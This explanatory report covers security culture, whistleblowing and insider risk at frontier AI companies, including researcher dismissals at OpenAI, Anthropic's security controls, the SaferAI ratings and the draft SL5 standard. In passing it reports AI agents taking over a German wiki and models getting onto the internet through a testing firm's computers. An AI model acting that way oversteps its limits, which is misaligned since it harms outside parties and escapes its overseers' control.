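*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) documents its method better. From January to March 2025, the RAND researchers interviewed 17 people from the federal government, the AI industry and the cybersecurity community, and published their questions. Starting from RAND's five security levels, they asked which measures AI companies found hardest to put in place and where the government could help. They then examined options including sharing intelligence about threats, having government teams test companies' defenses, and giving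 companies access to government programs for vetting staff.

These questions suited a study of policy but were not designed to find out whether employees follow the rules. Only some of the 17 respondents worked in the AI industry, and people asked where they need help have little reason to describe their colleagues' bad habits.

Mitch and colleagues also wrote that former employees of AI companies had described a lax approach to "safety and security". Their source was Perrigo's article about Gladstone, not their own interviews. In that article, one anonymous person described a lax approach to safety at one unnamed company. Readers who find the same complaint in both places might think two research teams had heard it independently, but only Gladstone had.

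### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

In April 2024, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Pavel Izmailov and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Silicon UK reported that, after an internal investigation, the company had accused both of leaking information, but that it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models or methods. He later sent it to board members and received a formal warning for it. He said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had checked for sensitive material and then shared with three outside researchers for comment. According to Aschenbrenner,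 the company told him it was firing him instead of giving him another warning because of the memo.

The blogger thezvi cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner's account was only one side of the story, though OpenAI had not responded to it for more than a week. In July, OpenAI told the New York Times that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his dismissal and that it disagreed with his description of its security. It added that, before he joined, it had dealt with the 2023 intrusion into its messaging system and told the board about it.

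A board is supposed to oversee the company, so there is little security reason to punish an employee for sending directors the memo, which said that secrets were badly protected. A company has more reason to object to an employee sending the document to outsiders, because it cannot let each researcher decide alone what is safe to share. Aschenbrenner said that asking outside researchers for comments was normal at OpenAI at the time. If so, the company was enforcing a rule that its staff did not yet take seriously. Both accounts could be partly true if the document gave OpenAI grounds for a dismissal and the memo made managers less lenient.

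### Three dismissals in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside group that OpenAI had let in to study its agents' behavior. Wang managed safety programs.

OpenAI told CBS News that the three researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later said that they had broken clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not said publicly what each did. Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward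 questions* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on October 8 in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The table combines the letter with their social media statements, which Forlini (2026) collected in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

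| Person | Reason the person gives for the dismissal | The person's defense |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was the way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written |
| Wang | OpenAI told her it was her access to an executive's email | The access was for recruiting; she had asked for its removal, and she reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |
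| Balesni | He believes he put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, and kept his managers informed |

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor the models. All three denied giving *The Information* details for an article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model.

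The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI refers to established procedures, while Korbak and colleagues wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". Both statements could be true, because a company may have a clear general rule about confidential information but no rule about what an outside investigator may see. In that case, Korbak would have had to choose between answering METR's questions and waiting for permission that nobody was responsible for giving.

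If OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals are a sign of a stronger security culture. Texas Tech's safety office could not make professors follow its rules, whereas OpenAI would have enforced its rules against respected researchers. If the researchers' account is right, OpenAI punished people for doing their jobs, and in Wang's case for something she had reported herself. We can't tell from the public evidence which account is closer to the truth. OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of violations, but only people who have seen its investigation can judge that claim.

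The three also wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. That is plausible, but they no longer worked at the company and did not say how many people were affected. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats took the concern seriously enough to ask Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect whistleblowers. They also asked him to keep the company's pause on its models until independent oversight existed.

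### Telling fewer people and telling the right ones

Security specialists want as few people as possible to know a secret, while safety specialists want news of a problem to reach everyone who might fix it. Before the attack on Hugging Face, the OpenAI leaders who needed to know what some staff had noticed did not hear about it. Stricter limits on sharing information would make such failures more likely unless someone has the job of passing warnings to the people who need them.

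The conflict between keeping confidentiality and warning people is greater when those people work outside the company. According to Nolan, OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki, and disclosed it only after independent researchers had made it public. An employee who wanted to warn the wiki's owners would have had to break confidentiality.

Outside safety groups are attractive targets for spies, particularly if they work with several companies. A researcher who redacts a document may miss a detail whose value only a rival would recognize. It is therefore reasonable to require a second person to approve what goes out, provided that this person answers quickly and does not use secrecy to hide embarrassing facts.

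In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. In return, they accepted that staff should use it before going public and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline run by the company meets only part of the request, since it does not help employees who think the company is ignoring concerns.

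Korbak and colleagues made a more modest request, for a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI could provide this without revealing any secrets by listing what each outside group may see and recording who approved each exception. That record would make a dispute like Korbak's much easier to resolve.

### Could aviation's system work?

American pilots can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. It removes identifying details, then publishes the reports in a searchable database. Pilots would be less willing to report their mistakes to the FAA itself, because it can take away their licenses.

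If the FAA learns of a violation from a source other than the pilot's report, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed a report within ten days. The waiver applies only if the mistake was unintentional and the pilot had committed no other violation in the previous five years. It does not cover crimes or accidents.

These limits address part of what makes a just culture difficult in security. An investigator who cannot promise leniency to everyone can still promise not to punish honest errors that staff report promptly, and can use login records to check whether an error was honest. A spy could report a theft as a mistake, but doing so would draw attention to it.

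The larger difficulty is that a full security report can itself contain the secret. If an AI researcher has pasted an unpublished training method into an outside chatbot, they have to identify the method before anyone can judge the damage. NASA can publish a pilot's account of landing on the wrong runway because it reveals nothing secret, but publishing the researcher's full report would make the method public.

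A company could divide such a report in two. The first part would record which service received material from a restricted project and when, giving the security team enough to act on. The second part would describe the method and go only to someone already cleared for the project. The rest of the staff would learn that a colleague had pasted restricted material into a chatbot and what the company had changed as a result. This should work for most honest mistakes. In a small project, though, colleagues could easily guess who made the report, so the promise of leniency matters more than anonymity.

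Staff who report concerns about their company's leaders need someone outside the company who can keep secrets. A 1998 law lets employees of American intelligence agencies take urgent concerns involving classified information to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members are allowed to hear them. AI company staff have no equivalent with comparable technical knowledge, so they have turned to groups such as METR, which have that knowledge but no legal status.

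### What the law protects

SB 53, the California law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report them or enforcing contracts that forbid such reports. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

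SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and to follow what they publish. An employee who sees the company ignoring its own policy on weights may therefore be able to report a violation. The requirement does not mention algorithmic secrets, so a report that the company fails to protect them would be harder to bring under the law.

Whether an employee is protected also depends on who receives the report.

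| Who receives the report | Protected in California? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A manager, or a colleague with authority to fix the problem | Yes | The company may do nothing |
| The company's anonymous channel, compulsory for the largest developers | Yes | Few people may know the facts, so the reporter may be easy to identify |
| The state attorney general or a federal authority | Yes | Officials may need technical help to judge the report |
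| METR or another private safety group | Apparently not | The employee can lose their job |
| A journalist | Apparently not | The same, and rivals can read the article |

The last two rows follow the reading of Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, whom Nolan quotes. Bullock knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organizations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. On that reading, the law would not protect Korbak for anything he told METR, even if OpenAI dismissed him for that reason alone. It would probably not have protected Aschenbrenner for what he shared with outside readers either. It would have been more likely to protect him for his memo to the board, if it covered his job.

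SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, so competitors cannot use that law to obtain them. A 2016 federal law also protects people who report a suspected violation by revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer.

The European Union's whistleblower rules were due to cover breaches of its AI Act from August 2026. They go further than California's because they can protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act or when the danger to the public is imminent. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, so poor security can itself be reported as a breach. In the United States, a Senate bill introduced in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would expressly cover security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI.

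These laws protect people who report wrongdoing or danger, but unlike the aviation system, none of them protects employees who report their own honest mistakes. A company can offer that protection itself, and it has good reason to, because most leaks of passwords and files probably begin with such a mistake.

### How much insiders can tell

Current employees who criticize their company usually do so anonymously. All four people who signed the 2024 letter while working at OpenAI withheld their names. This protected their jobs, but readers could not check what they knew or whether they worked closely with the models. People who speak under their own names have often left on bad terms, so they are free to be honest but also have a motive to exaggerate. Current employees who own shares in the company have a motive to play down problems, because news of bad security could make those shares less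 valuable.

Contracts can also keep staff from speaking publicly. Signatories of the 2024 open letter said that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. A few weeks earlier, Vox had revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it and threatened to cancel valuable shares if they refused. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms. Former staff's silence before then is therefore very weak evidence that they were satisfied.

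Staff testimony also becomes less informative as security improves. In a company with strict compartments, employees know only their own projects and cannot say whether other teams are careless. If an employee has seen many lapses across the whole company, that is also evidence that the company allows wide access.

Documents would make these accounts much easier to trust. The whistleblowers at Penn State and Georgia Tech took specific claims about contracts and security scores to court, where the government could compare them with records. Both sides in the OpenAI disputes have made statements, but so far no one has published the memo or the findings of the company's investigations.

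A staff survey would avoid some of these problems by asking everyone the same questions, but no leading AI company appears to have published one about security. Companies do publish staff surveys on other subjects, such as one Anthropic released in December 2025 in which 132 of its engineers and researchers described how AI had changed their work. Publishing a security survey is riskier because a finding that many employees share passwords, for example, would help an attacker. A company could give the detailed answers to an outside auditor and publish only the response rate and how the results had changed since the previous year.

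Some figures may come from California instead. Beginning in 2027, SB 53 requires the state's attorney general to publish an annual anonymized summary of reports from AI company employees. Like official counts of laboratory accidents, the summary will leave out anything people chose not to report.

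## Security programs at AI companies and how outsiders rate them

AI companies have published much more about their security rules than about how their staff follow them. Anthropic has released a security standard, regular risk reports and a list of goals with deadlines. The public knows about recent changes at OpenAI and Meta mainly from a newspaper. Anthropic's practices are therefore the easiest to examine, but not necessarily the best or the worst.

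### Anthropic's standard of May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological or similar weapons. Its policy required any model with that ability to meet a stronger security standard, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company adopted the standard as a precaution, and describes some of the more than 100 new controls this involved.

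Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers fewer insiders than RAND's similarly named SL3, which should stop an employee with good access. Anthropic aimed to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, such as a salesperson, who neither had nor could request access to the systems that process model weights. It excluded insiders who had such access, such as an engineer who worked with the weights, and state agencies that specifically target Anthropic. Several of the controls would hinder the engineer too, but Anthropic did not promise that they would be enough.

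Anthropic also acknowledged that it was still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls. Georgia Tech's laboratory without antivirus software allegedly operated under a similar exception. Anthropic reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent it had expected to need. Outside auditors had suggested important improvements to an early design, but Anthropic did not say what they were.

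### Four controls and the habits they disturb

The most unusual of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. It works because weights are so large. If a model takes up two terabytes, a thief with a connection of 100 gigabits per second could copy it in under three minutes. At 10 megabits per second, copying would take more than 18 days, which gives the security team time to notice. In 2025 the limits were preliminary and not yet that strict. Anthropic found that setting them was also useful because it had to work out where its data was going.

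Researchers can no longer move a model to other machines whenever that is convenient. But the limit does not protect algorithmic secrets. A ten-page description of a training method might be 50 kilobytes, which would pass through the same connection in 0.04 seconds.

Two-person approval makes it harder for researchers to follow a hunch alone late at night. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's permission, which expires automatically. If 20 people can approve each other's requests, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being willing to steal, there is an 18 percent chance that the group includes at least one thief but less than a 2 percent chance that it includes at least two. The second person must read the requests for this protection to work. Someone who receives ten a day from trusted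 colleagues may soon approve them all without reading them, and the company would again depend on one person's honesty.

A computer with an approved-software list runs only programs that the company has accepted, so an employee who opens a harmful attachment does much less damage. The list also slows down researchers who are used to downloading a new tool and trying it within minutes. Anthropic put such a list on staff devices but expected it and the accompanying monitoring software to block only less sophisticated malware. The company also required extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code, and used Claude to help review routine changes so that engineers would wait less.

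Staff vetting conflicts with the academic custom of working with the best people, wherever they come from. The most detailed plan for vetting is in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft that assigns every job to one of five levels according to what the person can access. All staff would fill in a form modeled on the US government's long security clearance questionnaire. They would also report foreign contacts at the third level, give notice of travel at the fourth, and accept post-employment restrictions at the fifth. The company would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

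The draft concedes that a private employer cannot search intelligence files, so it may well miss a candidate whom a foreign agency has prepared. Vetting may also make researchers with ties to China more reluctant to report problems. In February 2026, Anthropic listed a trial of continuous vetting for high-risk jobs among several possible projects (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026), but that April it chose two others.

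### Anthropic's hardening in 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives two main reasons. The company's new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company's own use of AI agents had outgrown its older access controls. The effort also followed the two leaks in March, which that account does not mention.

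The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers spent two to three months on this, their work came to roughly 25 to 40 person-years, not counting the researchers' time or the product delays.

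Anthropic says it reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems containing weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless someone had allowed it. These changes work even when an employee is careless. But Anthropic did not publish the number of accounts before and after, so outsiders cannot tell how large the reduction was.

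The effort did not cover evaluations run by outside suppliers such as Irregular. Anthropic later admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense for those evaluations.

Anthropic disclosed misuse by another supplier's staff in its August 2026 Risk Report, the second in a series about the dangers its models pose. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors who label training data had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview. This may be the same incident that reporters revealed in April. Anthropic's own monitoring did not catch the misuse. The company learned of it from an outside tip, then contained it within 90 minutes.

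A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes another late discovery in the 186-page document, which is that Anthropic took 11 months to notice a gap in the filters meant to block dangerous chemical and biological requests. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, took a moderately positive view of the disclosures, assuming that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Having to rely on that assumption is the difficulty with any report a company writes about itself. But a company that only wanted to look good would probably have left out the filter gap.

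### Goals with deadlines

Anthropic also publishes a list of goals, its Frontier Safety Roadmap. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic (2026) wants central records of all its critical AI development, which AI would search for worrying behavior by people and models. Researchers would have to get used to software monitoring their work. By July 1, 2027, the company aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. Outsiders cannot check this goal because the list is not public. All full-time employees receive the complete roadmap, including the parts that Anthropic removes from the public version to avoid helping attackers. This helps staff hold managers to their promises, but it shares sensitive information more widely than compartmentalization normally allows.

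Critics point out that Anthropic can change the goals. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complained that they are public goals but not commitments. The record of changes partly addresses this criticism because it shows when the company falls behind. For example, Anthropic planned a small trial of research on networks cut off from the internet, but in May 2026 it postponed the first phase from May 15 to September 30. At the time, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

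By October, Anthropic had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had spent most of its effort testing how much isolation slows people down, and had given physical security less attention than planned. It has not published the test results, although the loss of productivity is what other companies most need to know to decide whether to do the same.

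### OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind

*OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report from November 2026. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and what the newspaper calls "tented spaces". It keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. In August 2025, it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Meta closes its Superintelligence Lab's building to other employees, and even senior vice presidents need prior approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees.

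The newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans, so these details are less certain than a published standard. They still suggest a change from the open office of a research group, where people learn what others are doing over lunch. Experienced investigators are likely to recognize recruitment attempts that a computer scientist would miss. But they may have little experience persuading researchers to accept rules, and Groves's disputes with the physicists at Los Alamos show how hard that can be.

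Google DeepMind's frontier safety framework is one of the few that refer to RAND's security levels, so readers can look up which attackers the company means to stop. The company gives reasons for each level, such as the lasting harm that theft of a very capable model could do. But it describes stronger security as "recommended", which leaves it free not to adopt it.

### Rating what companies promise

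*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the published frameworks of 12 companies for the nonprofit SaferAI. Each framework was scored from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice for each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

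Scores for security measures ranged from 0 to 74 percent, the widest range of any safeguard rated. Amazon scored highest, with a framework that includes nearly three pages on security and names particular encryption standards.

| Company | Security measures described | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% | 21% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 49% | 25% | 18% |
| Anthropic | 40% | 49% | 34% |
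| OpenAI | 40% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 10% | 15% | 21% |
| xAI | 0% | 16% | 16% |

Microsoft and Amazon, which did not begin as research groups, both score below Anthropic and OpenAI on governance, meaning who makes decisions about risk, who can challenge them, and who checks. This suggests that academic origins are not the main reason for weak governance. But Google DeepMind, the oldest of the three research groups, scored only 12 percent, so the comparison doesn't show that academic origins help either. Amazon's and Microsoft's higher scores for security measures fit the academic explanation better, although both companies sell cloud computing and have long experience describing their security to customers.

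The scores for risk culture are the most relevant to habits but the least credible, because a company could raise its score considerably by adding a paragraph. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less. NVIDIA led with 75 percent, partly for writing that it embeds "risk-aware practices" in daily work and holds regular safety drills. Anthropic got 50 percent for compulsory security training, which the phishing trials suggest will change little. xAI also got 50 percent, for saying that it might survey its employees, although it had described no security measures.

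Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they rated companies' promises, not their conduct. They cite xAI, which released a model without the accompanying document on test results that it had committed to publish. Such ratings can also understate a company's security. Meta scored 10 percent for the security measures in its framework, yet it reportedly keeps its own vice presidents out of its leading laboratory. A careful security team may also prefer to keep the details of its defenses out of public documents, which would lower its score.

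The ratings are also dated, since they cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that came third overall and second on governance. The criteria come from a paper led by Siméon Campos, who is also one of the raters, so it would not be surprising if a framework that SaferAI helped write fit them well. The raters published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can at least check those for G42.

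### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, wrote the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the draft standard that contains the five vetting levels. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so, so the standard concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

Under the draft, a company would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection and keep the weights in even more isolated areas of that network, called weight enclaves. Everyone would work in rooms without wireless devices and, as far as safety codes allow, without windows. Two interlocking doors at the entrance would stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. At least two people with the highest level of vetting would have to be present at all times, and everyone else would need an escort.

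Researchers could still try out new code fairly freely on the wider isolated network, but any program run in the enclaves would first have to pass tests and receive a digital signature. The draft also bans interactive coding in the enclaves (writing a few lines, looking at the result and writing a few more). This would be especially hard on interpretability researchers, who study the numbers inside a model to learn how it works and often need to explore. They could still work interactively on less capable models outside the enclaves, but the inner workings of the most capable models matter most for safety.

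The draft would also make it harder to train one model at several sites, because transfers above the data limit would have to move between enclaves on encrypted disks. The drafters admit that this may make such training infeasible. They are unsure whether private vetting can be good enough and whether anyone can reliably detect training data an attacker has tampered with. Today's AI chips also lack some of the protections they want, and chipmakers need years to add them.

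Gekker and colleagues likewise favor protecting weights in hardware. This would make security depend less on people's habits, though it would do less to protect methods.

Some of the people behind these proposals could profit from them. The acknowledgments of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* name executives of Irregular, the testing firm whose computers let four companies' models onto the internet, and of ZeroRISC and Tinfoil, which sell security technology. They also list Gil Gekker, apparently the same Gekker who led the paper on security priorities, as chief of staff to Irregular's chief executive. OpenAI's security chief and several Anthropic employees also contributed, which provides some balance because their companies would have to pay for the measures. The draft says the people it names do not necessarily endorse all of it. Requirements that a company can meet only by buying something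 probably deserve the most skepticism.

### RAND's four options

A security standard does little unless it is enforced. Mitch and colleagues examined seven systems that enforce security rules in American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The systems worked better when they combined a capable authority, clear requirements, compliance checks and penalties. The research security program for universities is weak on compliance checks because each university certifies its own compliance.

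They then compared four options for AI companies.

| Option | How it would work | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | A law covers all developers of high-risk models, with inspections, simulated attacks by the government, and power to suspend operations | High | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Developers that want government customers must pass a security review | Medium | Medium | Medium |
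| Industry certification | Developers volunteer for binding standards and outside audits, and can lose their certificate | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation | Companies choose their own practices, with government help such as intelligence about threats | Low | Low | None imposed |

The ratings are reasoned judgments rather than measurements. Philanthropic donors paid for the research, including Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long supported work on AI risk. RAND says donors have no influence on its findings.

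Mitch and colleagues did not recommend a single option, because the best choice depends on how much harm a theft could do. They thought strict government rules might be warranted if a stolen model could contribute to a catastrophe. History also supports such rules, since biologists showed little sign of adopting background checks voluntarily, and inspectors who could impose fines reduced injuries in factories. An important objection is that the inspectors would know every company's weaknesses, so spies would try to recruit them too.

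California's SB 53 falls between the first and last options. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, but the company decides what to promise in it. This could encourage the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues marked down, because a company that commits to less is less likely to be fined.

### What secrecy costs research

Dividing researchers into compartments limits what a spy can learn by limiting what colleagues can learn from each other. In a group of 200 researchers, 19,900 pairs could exchange ideas, and a spy in the group could hear about everything. If the company splits the group into ten closed teams of 20, the spy hears about only one team's work, roughly a tenth of the total, but the number of pairs who can exchange ideas also falls by about 90 percent, to 1,900.

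Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on which conversations it prevents. Most of those 19,900 pairs would never have had anything useful to tell each other. If managers can predict who will need to talk, they can put those people on the same team and lose little. The Los Alamos scientists thought nobody could predict this, and AI researchers often say the same about their own field. No published study has measured the effect of losing such conversations at an AI company.

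The strongest case for staying open is that a company can keep its lead by inventing faster than others can steal. Better methods alone are estimated to make training about 2.8 times as efficient each year. If secrecy slowed a company's research by 20 percent, its methods would make training only about 2.3 times as efficient after a year, leaving the company more than two months behind where it could have been. Competitors that had stayed open would gain that time on it without stealing anything.

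This argument works against a single theft, because stolen methods soon become outdated, but not against a spy who stays. If an employee passes on every new method within a month, the rival is never more than a month behind in knowledge, however fast the company moves, and moving faster only gives the rival better methods sooner. The argument is also much weaker for weights, since few researchers need to copy them and a finished model is useful to a thief right away. A company can therefore restrict the weights tightly without slowing research much, and reserve closed teams for the few methods that would help a rival most.

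Secrecy also reduces outside scrutiny. Outsiders first revealed many of the known security failures at AI companies, and the secrecy that protects a company's valuable methods can also hide its dangerous mistakes. Defenders of strict security reply that outsiders need evidence about risks, not instructions for building a model, and that a few trusted evaluators can see that evidence inside the company. Anthropic recently committed to embedding independent evaluators and plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments can support such access and protect the evaluators' independence.

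That independence would be harder to protect at the highest security level. Under the SL5 draft, an evaluator who needed to enter a room with access to the weights would have to pass the company's own vetting or accept an escort from its staff. The company could delay or exclude a critic and cite security as the reason. Having a government agency clear evaluators would largely solve this, as long as the agency had no stake in the result.

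Evaluators also need permission to publish what they find. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. Anthropic later took a small step in that direction in April 2026, when it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its board, to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.
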